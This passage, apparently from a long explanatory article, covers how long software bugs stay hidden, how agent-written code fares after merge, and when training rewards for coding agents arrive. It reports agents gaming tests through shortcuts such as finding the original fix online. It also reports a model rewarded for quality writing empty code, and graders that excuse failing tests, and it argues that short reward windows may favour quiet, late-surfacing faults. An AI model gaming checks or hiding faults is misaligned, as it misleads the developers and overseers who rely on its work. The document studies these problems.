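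Bugs also last longer in code that few people run. In Qu's data, bugs lasted longest on average in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in cars (4.2 years), and in SCTP, a niche network protocol (4.0 years). Graphics bugs averaged 1.4 years. Qu attributes the difference to how much testing each area gets, especially from fuzzers. According to a reader's comment under Corbet's article, many kernel teams now fold a quick fix into the original commit, leaving no separate record, whereas the networking team doesn't. This would remove short lags from the other teams' figures, raising their averages, so it can't explain why networking bugs seem to last longer.

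A popular project isn't necessarily well examined. Iannone and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a flaw's lag and the number of stars GitHub users had given the project. People can even work on a faulty file for years without noticing the flaw. In CivetWeb, a small web server, developers made 1,692 changes to a file of more than 19,000 lines before somebody removed a flaw from it by correcting two comparisons. Those developers were working on other things and had no reason to check the faulty lines.

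How long a bug stays hidden may depend on who reviews the code and when it was committed. In a follow-up to Qu's analysis, Pebblebed, the fund that published both, reports that kernel bugs from weekend commits take 45% longer to fix, and that 117 "super-reviewers" catch bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else. Neither figure shows a cause, and the fast reviewers may work on code where bugs are easier to notice.

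Researchers disagree about whether some types of security flaw are harder to find. In Li and Paxson's data, the median lag was 230 days for SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands in a form field, and 781 days for buffer overflows, where a program reads or writes past the end of its allotted memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types across their whole dataset, but within Linux, Chromium or Firefox the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the differences mostly come from the kind of project, since SQL injection occurs in web applications and buffer overflows occur in C programs, which tend to have longer lags for every type of flaw. This is convincing for most types, but race conditions may be an exception. They have the longest average lag in both Qu's kernel data and Alexopoulos's, although Qu identified them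 only by keywords in commit messages.

### Are defects coming to light sooner?

Qu's figures seem to show dramatic progress:

| Year introduced | Average lag in years | Known bugs | Fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 11,090 | 69% |

Qu warns that the falling averages are an effect of censoring, but regards the last column as real progress and credits better fuzzers, better analysis tools and more reviewers. But the 0% for 2010 isn't a believable measure of bug-finding, because it would mean that kernel developers took more than a year to fix every bug they introduced that year. A better explanation is that they rarely wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time, so a bug from 2010 fixed in 2011 left no label, while one fixed in 2020 probably did. The figure for 2014 has the same problem to a lesser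 degree.

The comparison between 2018 and 2022 is fairer, but censoring still affects it. The percentages are shares of the bugs known in January 2026. By then, people had had at least seven years to find the 2018 bugs, but as little as three to find the 2022 bugs. Developers fixed about 7,650 of the 2022 bugs within a year and about 3,440 after more than a year. For 2018, the number fixed after more than a year is already about 5,210. If the 2022 number rises to match, the share of 2022 bugs fixed within a year will fall from 69% to 59%, erasing two thirds of the apparent improvement since 2018.

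Corbet's article gives an example of this effect. In 2022, LWN counted the bugs that each kernel release had introduced and fixed. From version 5.0, released in 2019, developers seemed to be fixing more bugs than they introduced. Corbet didn't expect the result to last. When he repeated the count in September 2025, the turning point had moved to version 5.8 because people had since found more bugs in the releases in between.

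Alexopoulos and colleagues instead grouped security flaws by the year of the fix. The average lag rose by 43 days per year overall, with clear increases in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server but none in Firefox. The code is also getting older, which leaves room for longer lags, so the rise doesn't prove that people are getting slower at finding flaws. In Firefox, the average age of the code fell slightly, and so did the average lag. The distribution of lags kept its exponential shape as the average rose. This is evidence against a more hopeful explanation, that developers now introduce fewer flaws and mostly old ones remain to be found, because short lags should then have become rarer relative to long ones.

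The same researchers also tested whether modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016, affected how long flaws stayed hidden. They expected the average lag of memory-related flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered old flaws, and then to fall as they caught new ones early. AI systems that search old code could have the same effect. In Linux, the lags of memory-related flaws followed the same trend as those of other flaws. Two of the five longest-lasting flaws in their verified data were in USB drivers, and the fuzzer syzkaller found them about 13 years after their introduction. A researcher had already reported a batch of USB flaws from fuzzing in 2017, and he found more when he resumed the work in 2019. However, flaws that a fuzzer catches before release rarely get a CVE number, so comparing lags would miss much of the benefit of fuzzing.

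Kernel developers may therefore be catching new bugs somewhat faster than in 2018, but these studies contain no good evidence that people are finding security flaws any sooner.

### What arrives within a week, a quarter and a year

For anyone who wants to learn from late failures, the useful figure is the share of them that becomes known by a given date.

| Known defects | Within 7 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
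|---|---|---|---|
| Ten GitHub projects | At least a quarter in 4 projects, less in 6 | At least half in 4 projects, a quarter to a half in 6 | At least three quarters in 7 projects, less in 3 |
| Linux kernel bugs | Not given | Less than half | 57% |
| Security flaws in 11 C/C++ projects | About 0.5% | About 6% | About 20% |

The entries for the GitHub projects follow from Cabral and colleagues' quartiles. For the security flaws, the first two shares come from the exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted, 1 − e^(−t/1501), with t in days. The curve slightly overestimates the share of flaws that developers had fixed after short lags, giving 11.7% after 188 days when the real share was 10%. The one-year figure is close to the 20% that the researchers observed after 376 days.

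A team that waits three months can thus expect to hear about a good part of its ordinary bugs, though less than half in most of these projects. It will hear about very few of its security flaws in that time, and after a year about four fifths of the flaws that eventually become known will still be hidden. All six samples come from open-source projects, and Li and Paxson caution that their findings might not carry over to closed-source software, where outsiders can't read the code.

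These percentages are also too high as shares of all defects, because they leave out the ones that nobody has found. If a third of the kernel's bugs are never found, the share fixed within a year is 57% × 2/3, or 38%. Nobody knows the real fraction. Some flaws are also found by people who don't report them, so the date of the fix doesn't show when the flaw was first discovered. Cook points to two kernel flaws that attackers had boasted about or advertised for sale before the developers knew of them.

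The kernel release of September 2025 fixed 245 bugs that the previous release had introduced. It also fixed two that had been in the code since at least 2005, which no earlier count of the kernel's known bugs had included.

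## What happens to agent-written code after merge

Almost everything known about detection lag comes from human-written code, some of it decades old. Coding agents began opening pull requests in large numbers only around May 2025, so nobody has followed much of their code for longer than a year. In that time, developers don't seem to have changed agent-written lines more often than human-written ones. They have probably had to fix more bugs in the agent-written lines, although the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

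### A year of changes in 182 projects

Xia and Miller tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between 1 May 2025 and 31 May 2026. Each project had at least ten pull requests from agents, spread over three months or more, and at least ten from people. A commit counted as an agent's if its author name, email address or signature (such as a line naming Claude as co-author) matched a known agent. Developers can paste in generated code without leaving such a trace, so some of the "human" code probably came from an AI, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

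By the end of May 2026, later commits had changed or deleted 34% of the human lines but only 24% of the agent lines. The agent lines were newer on average, and agents and people worked on different mixes of projects, so this gap doesn't show that the agents' code was better. When Xia and Miller compared lines of the same age in the same project, the hazard ratio was 1.11, meaning that developers changed agent lines at an 11% higher rate. The 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fits the data, runs from 0.85 to 1.45 and includes 1, so there was no clear difference.

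The reasons for the changes did differ. Agent-written lines were more likely than human-written ones to be changed to fix a bug, and the scanners that Xia and Miller ran on each commit raised more warnings about agent code.

| What Xia and Miller counted | Agent rate divided by human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change to a line | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Corrective maintenance | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
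| Bug fixes only | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fixes only | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reverts only | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |
| Security warnings in new code | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| High-severity security warnings | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |
| Known vulnerabilities in added libraries | 1.10 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| High-severity library vulnerabilities | 1.15 | 1.08 to 1.23 |

Within 180 days of merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Fixes came fastest for both groups in the first few weeks, and the gap between them opened early and then stayed about the same. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and agents made the rest.

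The scanner results don't depend on somebody noticing a fault, which is why their intervals are so much narrower. But a warning is not a confirmed flaw. Semgrep scans source code for patterns that are often dangerous, and some of its warnings are false alarms. The library scanner checks the outside code that a project uses against a list of published vulnerabilities, but it can't determine whether the project ever runs the vulnerable part.

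Xia and Miller also compared months within projects. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. For commits by people, the odds were 8.6% higher. This is consistent with agents leaving bugs for people to fix, but also with a project bringing in agents just as it enters a period with many bugs, such as the months after a launch.

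Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review tended to have a higher hazard ratio for agent code, by about 6% for every ten percentage points. This is one of the least certain findings, and it doesn't show that unreviewed agent code has more bugs. The hazard ratio in this analysis covers every later change to a line, not only bug fixes. The review rate also covers all of a project's pull requests, so it doesn't show whether the agents' changes were the unreviewed ones.

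The statistical evidence is also borderline. Going from review of everything to review of nothing would multiply the ratio by 1.75, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.04. Xia and Miller chose this characteristic and five others after screening a longer list on the same data, which makes a chance result more likely. Together, the six explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weak testing, like missing reviews, was associated with higher ratios, but in their results, projects that changed more test files had higher ratios (a multiplier of 1.90, with an interval from 0.85 to 4.26).

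### How the measurement changes the verdict

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. They started with 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests, all merged before August 2025, had added to 215 projects, and followed them until the end of that year. Removing copied-in libraries and machine-generated files left 644,177 lines. Most of the removed lines came from one bundled file in a human pull request. Without the removed files, later commits changed 25.0% of the lines from human pull requests, compared with 46.5% when those files were included.

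The study analysed Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks, separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. It included 88 versions of the analysis, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents. Each version used a different combination of defensible choices, such as whether to count lines or pull requests, and whether to compare code within each project or across all of them.

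The supervised agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in 42 of the 44 versions, although the difference was statistically clear in only 24. Copilot accounts for most of this pattern. Its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects.

The conclusion about Devin depended on how Rahman and colleagues computed the uncertainty. The table shows how often each conclusion occurred in the 22 versions of the analysis that compare Devin's code with human code across all projects.

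| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code lasts longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent evidence | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines in the same pull request are related | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Lines in the same project are related | 1 | 18 | 3 |

If a developer replaces a 5,000-line module that Devin wrote, the first assumption treats that single decision as 5,000 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. Treating the lines of a project as related corrects for this. In the version that counts every line equally, this correction widened the interval for Devin's hazard ratio from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times. In 35% of the shuffles, at least three versions showed "Devin's" code changing sooner, so the three such results in the last row could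 easily be chance.

One pull request also had a large influence on Devin's result. It accounted for 42% of all the Devin lines, adding 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and later commits changed fewer than 5% of those lines. Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally and 1.19 if every pull request does. Both methods are valid, but the first gives larger pull requests more weight.

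None of the 22 comparisons within projects showed a clear difference for Devin, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code. With so few, the analysis could only have detected a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so the result isn't evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

### Which of Xia and Miller's results hold up

Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's design as closely as their own data allowed. With all agents pooled, they also found no clear difference in how soon developers changed agent-written and human-written lines in the same project (hazard ratio 0.92, p = 0.68).

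In the re-run, the higher rate of corrective maintenance depended on how the commits were sorted. Sorting mainly by keywords in the commit messages gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning that agent code needed fewer fixes than human code. Sorting with language models gave 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and 0.14). The re-run did not cover the scanner warnings, the effect of a growing share of agent code or the link with missing reviews.

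Keyword rules can misclassify commits. One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", reformats 128 lines that Devin had written. Because the message contains "fix", the rules count all 128 lines as having needed correction. Two of the three language models labelled the commit as an improvement to working code.

Rahman and colleagues compared both methods with a person's labels for 618 commits. They measured agreement with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models scored 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as the agreement between two people (0.68). Xia and Miller's mix of rules and a language model scored 0.94, but on only 100 commits, which one of them had labelled.

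Xia and Miller's rules therefore seem better than the ones that produced the 0.68, which deserves little weight. The 1.37 lies well within Xia and Miller's interval of 1.05 to 2.12. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem in the same file within 30 days. The odds of such a fix were 62% higher after an agent's pull request than after a person's.

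After correcting for the language models' mistakes, however, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed agent code were fixing defects, about the same share as for human code. Agent code probably needs somewhat more bug fixing in its first months, but "49% more" is one estimate with a wide interval, and it could be far off for any particular agent or project. In the weave project, later commits changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human lines.

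### The first three weeks

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) looked at much shorter periods. They sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin) and 1,560 from people, all from merged pull requests. They checked what remained of each commit after three days, one week and three weeks.

After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every line they had added. The share was lower for every agent at all three checks. The differences were statistically clear but small, with a Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14. A value of −0.14 means that in random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, the human commit does better 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does.

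Large commits are more likely to fail this measure, because one changed line is enough. Suppose every line has a 1% chance of changing within three weeks, independently of the others. A 60-line commit then survives intact 55% of the time, and a 376-line commit only 2% of the time. In Popescu and colleagues' data, the median pull request was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. Size can't explain the whole difference, because Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's and its commits still survived intact less often.

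Popescu and colleagues also measured from the commit rather than the merge, and deliberately chose the agent's first real commit, before anyone had reviewed it. If a reviewer asked for a change and the agent made it the next day, the change would count against the original commit even though the review had worked as intended. In many projects the time between commit and merge is short, because the median human pull request was merged within half an hour, but in popular projects the median was about ten hours.

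Changes made soon after a merge may continue the original work rather than repair it. Rahman and colleagues found that when Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Of the 20 such changes they examined, 14 continued the work of the original pull request or a series it belonged to. An agent that splits a task into several pull requests will rewrite more of its recent code than one that submits it all in one.

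Rahman and colleagues applied a similar test to individual lines, and this time only some of the agents did worse than people. After three weeks, 96% of Copilot's lines and 93% of Codex's were unchanged, compared with 92% of human lines, 89% of Devin's, 82% of Claude Code's and 77% of Cursor's. In comparisons within the same projects, only Copilot differed clearly from people, and its lines lasted longer.

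### Reverts

A revert looks like the clearest sign of a bad change. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) found that about 890 of 33,580 pull requests by five agents (2.66%) contained at least one reverting commit. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot.

It isn't clear how many of these reverts came after a merge. The abstract says people judged the changes unsuitable "after integration", but the 2.66% is the share of pull requests that contain a reverting commit. Developers normally add commits to a pull request while it is still open, and reverting merged code usually requires a new one. Many of these reverts may therefore have been part of ordinary review, so the 2.66% can't be used as the rate at which projects undo agents' merged changes.

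The figures for Copilot fit that reading. Popescu and colleagues note that developers often ask Copilot for changes through review comments, so more of its trial and error happens inside the pull request. Copilot has the highest revert rate in Oukay's data, but its merged lines last longest in Rahman's. Catching mistakes before the merge could produce both results, although the two studies used different samples.

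Oukay and colleagues read 500 commits that reverted agent-written code by hand. In about 22%, the agent had caused unintended side effects or built something more elaborate than necessary. Another 22% undid code that didn't work correctly, 18% undid poor-quality code, and 12% dealt with problems in outside libraries that the agent had added or changed. More than half of the reverts thus had a main cause other than a functional bug.

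Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.42 is the better evidence on reverts after merge, but its interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to show whether agents' or people's merged code is reverted more often.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Maintainability debt is harder to observe, so researchers mostly count warnings from code-checking tools instead. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits that carried the signature of an AI coding tool, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran code-checking tools on the code before and after each commit and kept only the new warnings about lines the commit had changed. They then checked whether each warning was still there in the project's latest version.

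They found 484,366 such issues. Depending on the AI tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one. These figures imply an average of more than ten issues per affected commit. Of the issues, 89.3% were code smells, signs of poor structure that make code harder to work with but don't necessarily make it fail. The rest were possible bugs and security problems.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The researchers looked for projects with AI activity between January 2024 and March 2026, so some issues had had two years to disappear and others only days, and the figure is not a survival rate for any fixed period. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deletes the whole file without fixing the issue. The study followed only AI-written commits, so the figure doesn't show whether issues in human code disappear any faster.

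Some of the warnings pointed to real faults. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. Python doesn't detect an undefined constant until it runs the line that uses it, so the mistake remained in the project until the script crashed. A maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later. A code-checking tool could have reported the mistake on the day of the commit. In another project, Copilot wrote a command in a way that could let an attacker run other commands if user input ever reached it. A later commit removed the risk, with a message about improving security.

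Hao He and colleagues looked more directly at how maintainability debt affects projects, studying 807 GitHub projects whose developers had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary, development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and produced more warnings. Both increases lasted and eventually slowed the projects down, as one would expect from maintainability debt. But He and colleagues compared whole projects, so the result doesn't show how much of the added complexity came from Cursor and how much came from developers working faster. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that identify AI use by project, since a configuration file for an AI tool doesn't show which commits the tool wrote.

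None of these studies recorded how long later changes to the code took. The afternoon lost to four copies of the currency rule would appear in their data, if at all, as a code smell and slightly slower development that month.

### What a year of observation can show

Thirteen months is long enough to find many ordinary bugs, since developers in most of Cabral and colleagues' projects had fixed at least three quarters of the known defects within a year. If agents' bugs behave similarly, Xia and Miller's comparison of bug fixes covers a large share of the bugs that will eventually be found, at least for code from the first half of their study. But code merged in May 2026 had less than a month of follow-up.

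Security flaws are another matter. If agents merge code at a steady pace over T days, and the lifetimes of flaws follow an exponential curve with an average of m days, the share of flaws that developers have fixed by the end is

1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

For T = 395 and m = 1,501, the average Alexopoulos and colleagues found in large C and C++ programs, this gives about 12%. Xia and Miller's agents wrote more of their code late in the period, which would lower their true share, but it could be raised if flaws in the sample's newer and smaller projects have shorter lifetimes.

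Suppose that agents and people each merge 1,000 changes during those 395 days, and that 20 of the agents' changes contain a serious security flaw but only 10 of the people's do. By the end, developers would know of two or three flaws from the agents and about one from the people. Nobody could conclude from this that the agents were twice as likely to introduce a flaw. A standard formula for survival studies gives the number of known flaws needed for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference:

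(1.96 + 0.84)² / (¼ × (ln 2)²) ≈ 65

At a 12% discovery rate, that would take roughly 18,000 changes from each group. The hazard ratio of 1.20 for security fixes (interval 0.82 to 1.75) is therefore no reassurance about flaws that take years to find. Scanner warnings arrive earlier but cover only flaws that match a rule.

Longer follow-up helps, but requiring it can also change which pull requests are in the sample. When Rahman and colleagues kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's hazard ratio across projects rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The rise came from dropping newer pull requests, including the huge one in pdfme, rather than from problems appearing later. When they followed the same older pull requests for only five months, the ratio was already 1.72.

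Popescu and colleagues point out that companies were also modifying the agents, even during the three months their data covers. If security flaws in agent-written code last as long as those in large C and C++ programs, developers will have fixed half of the ones from May 2025 by about spring 2028.

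## When training rewards arrive and what they miss

Most of the security flaws in the code that agents wrote in May 2025 are probably still hidden, and companies have long since replaced the models that wrote it. The rewards used to train those models came within seconds or hours of each attempt, so they couldn't reflect anything that people learned about the code later.

### A timetable of signals

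| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type-checker messages | Seconds after each step | Undefined names, mismatched types | Valid code that computes the wrong thing |
| Tests | End of the attempt | Failures on the inputs in the tests | Other inputs, poor structure, cheating |
| Grading by another model | About 10 to 33 minutes later | Needless changes, workarounds, poor fit with the project | Faults that the grader doesn't think to check |
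| Accepting or ignoring a suggestion | About 10 seconds | Whether the suggestion looks useful | Whether it works |
| The user's next messages | Within about an hour | Misunderstandings and visible errors | Faults the user hasn't triggered |
| Persistence of an edit | Whenever the trainers check | Code that people soon delete or rewrite | Dormant faults, which persist |
| Bug report | 93 days in the invoice example | A fault that someone has met or found | Faults that nobody has reported |

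The earliest rewards come while the agent is still working. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a reward for every step, based partly on whether the step adds or removes error messages. Such messages would have caught the undefined constant that Copilot left in Intel's camera software, but not the missing currency conversion, because adding one number to another is valid code.

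The standard reward is still all-or-nothing, based on tests run at the end of the attempt. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but *CodeLift* (2026) finds that share an unreliable guide to the quality of a patch. One function may have a single difficult test and another a hundred trivial ones, many of which the old code already passed. If 99 of the invoice program's tests used one currency and one test used two, an agent that ignored conversion would score 99%. *CodeLift* therefore gives more weight to tests that fewer attempts pass. But weighting can't reveal the missing conversion if no test includes an invoice with two currencies.

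### How far tests can be trusted

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they may fail a different but equally good solution. *The Verification Horizon* describes worse cases among the tasks that the Qwen Team built from pull requests. Some tests checked functions that were not in the task description, and others passed only if the output contained a spelling mistake.

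The Qwen Team built a judge to remove such tasks. The judge is a language model that explores the repository and runs commands to decide whether the task description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what it requires. On the question about the tests, which is harder, the judge's best version reached 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels. The researchers then trained one of their models with and without the filter. The filtered training produced better results on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and about equal results on another. Bad tasks were also far more common among those that a model never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty of those tasks came from the tests.

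A second experiment dealt with agents that pass the tests by cheating, for example by finding the original fix online. The Qwen Team logged each attempt's commands, network accesses and edits, and reduced the reward when the log matched an entry on a list of known shortcuts. A reviewing model regularly looked for new shortcuts to add.

| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
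|---|---|---|
| Passed, no known shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a shortcut ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Took a shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The third row is the sum of the two rows above. A team that looked only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored model, which passed more often but solved far fewer tasks honestly. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the same monitor both applied the penalty and measured the result, so any shortcut it failed to detect would count as honest work. An honest attempt can still contain a latent defect, which can't be detected from a log of the agent's commands.

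Passing tests can miss problems that a person would notice straight away. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests without knowing who wrote them. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR concluded that they would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The adjustment is large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They rejected some agent-written patches for style or other code quality problems. Others broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and the tests had not detected this.

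The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current agents may do better. The maintainers' verdicts are also early evidence. A maintainer who reads the invoice change in March can miss the currency problem, just as the tests did.

### Graders and users

A model-based grader can distinguish between attempts that all pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe one that Xiaomi used in training. It examines all attempts at a task together, runs extra checks where needed, and ranks the passing ones on five criteria, including unnecessary changes and side effects. Each passing attempt then gets a factor f between 0 and 1, and its score becomes

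A = (1 − r) × f / f̄

where r is the share of attempts that passed and f̄ is the average factor among them. In the invoice example, three of eight attempts passed and each scored +0.625. If the grader gives them factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.2, their scores become about +0.91, +0.78 and +0.18. The total is unchanged, but the better solutions now get most of it.

The worst passing attempt still gets a positive score. If the grader also overlooks the missing conversion, the faulty attempt may rank first, because leaving it out makes the change smaller and tidier.

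After 28 training steps, Xiaomi's model solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. A copy trained on tests alone reached 58.5% at step 20 but fell to 50.2% by step 28. Claude Opus 5 also rated the graded model's work higher, at 4.03 out of 5 against 3.70. It used the same five criteria as the grader, so the rating shows that the training taught what the criteria describe, but not that the code will need fewer repairs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, warns of this circularity in several studies. It found no well-documented case in which researchers rewarded a model with a learned score for readability or maintainability and then measured the result with independent tools.

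Quality scores can also fail as rewards. The review cites a study in which a model rewarded only for quality wrote empty code or only comments, neither of which contains flaws to find. Graders also make mistakes. When the Qwen Team had models assess whole programs, some graders never ran the code, repaired bugs before grading it, or excused failing tests. With better instructions, the grader picked the best candidate in 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but adding more rules lowered the share to 59.6%.

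Grading also takes time. Dong and colleagues first graded with Claude Opus 5, which took about 2,000 seconds per group of attempts. A grader they trained themselves took about 600 seconds.

User reactions come from the people who want the work done, so they can reveal misunderstandings that no test covers. The Qwen Team labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages were neutral about the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually just move on to the next request, and so do users whose code has a dormant fault, which means silence doesn't indicate whether such a fault exists.

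The quickest feedback comes from code completion, where a model suggests the next few words or lines as a person types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training system that counts a suggestion as rejected unless the user accepts it within 10 seconds. In that time, the user can judge whether the suggestion looks right but can rarely run it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

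The company Cursor initially trains its Composer models in simulated projects. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists rewards for correct code, brevity, coding style and communication. The trainers also watched for strange behavior and added rewards to discourage it, for example when the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

A simulated project has no real user in it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor also trains on its customers' reactions, in a loop that the company made public in March 2026:

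1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint and records how they respond to its work.
2. It collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint on its evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, to look for regressions.
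5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

These are small improvements in things that users care about, though Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to last. Persistence is also an imperfect measure of correctness. The faulty invoice code would have lasted 100 days, until the fix of 9 June replaced it. If a developer had corrected the fault in the first week, the edit would have scored worse.

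Cursor keeps the cycle short so that its data stays on-policy, that is, from the current version of the model. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reason with the formula behind this kind of training:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

J is the average reward of a model with weights θ, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. R is the reward for that action. The formula gives the direction to move the weights so that each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its reward. But E has to average over actions that the current weights produce. Suppose an old checkpoint often left out error handling and the current one never does. Trainers who relied on complaints about the old code would discourage something the model no longer does, and would learn nothing from them about the mistakes it makes now.

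Statistical corrections for older data exist, but Jackson and colleagues prefer to use fresh data. Their rewards are noisy even then, and they expect older data to make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The cycle for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, was even shorter in September 2025, at 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor expects user feedback to take longer to arrive. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. It will still arrive months before most reports of latent defects.

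### How many updates fit into one detection lag

If Cursor's loop ran continuously at five hours per cycle, it would complete 90 × 24 / 5 = 432 cycles in 90 days. The table compares this with a company that releases a new model every 90 days.

| Time until the evidence arrives | Five-hour cycles completed | New models released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 33 | 0 |
| 90 days | 432 | 1 |
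| 1 year | 1,752 | 4 |
| 1,078 days | 5,174 | 11 |

The last row is the median lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for security flaws in large C and C++ programs. The 90-day release interval is realistic. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other companies released a named model every few months. Cursor introduced Composer in October 2025 and two successors, Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, by March 2026.

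A late report is somewhat less out of date than the number of cycles suggests. When Cursor trained Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, each step changed the weights so little that Cursor could compress the difference to a few gigabytes. Hundreds of small changes can add up, but they can also leave a tendency to make a particular mistake unchanged. A fault from 432 cycles ago may therefore still be typical of the current model, but the trainers would have to check, because the report describes only the earlier version.

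The delay is less of a problem for named model releases. A company that hears about an ordinary bug after three months can still use the report to prepare the next model or the one after that. But a report of a typical security flaw in a large C program would arrive eleven models too late.

### Could early rewards favour late failures?

Late faults are missing from the reward and, more worryingly, training may make them more common. If the reward stops at time T, a fault that surfaces after T doesn't lower it, so training may favour code whose faults take longer to surface over code that has fewer faults.

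Suppose a coding agent has two habits for handling a missing exchange rate. The loud habit is to write code that stops with an error message, and the quiet habit is to write code that assumes a rate of 1 and continues. The agent writes 1,000 changes with each habit, and 100 of the loud changes and 200 of the quiet ones are faulty. The lags follow the exponential distribution used earlier, with a median of 5 days for loud faults and 180 days for quiet ones.

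| Reward stops after | Loud faults penalised | Quiet faults penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 62 | 5 |
| 90 days | 100 | 59 |
| 180 days | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 100 | 151 |

In general, suppose a share p of changes is faulty and F(T) is the share of those faults found by time T. The reward then reflects p × F(T), but the full share p eventually harms the project, assuming that somebody finds every fault. With any window shorter than 180 days, the quiet habit gets the higher reward despite causing twice as many faults. Extending the window from a week to three months shrinks the habit's advantage but doesn't remove it.

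The argument depends on four premises:

- Nothing that happens after T changes the reward.
- The model's attempts differ in how long their faults stay hidden.
- Code whose faults surface late earns more before T, because it passes more tests, draws fewer complaints or takes less effort.
- The habit carries over from training to real projects, and nothing else in the training counteracts it.

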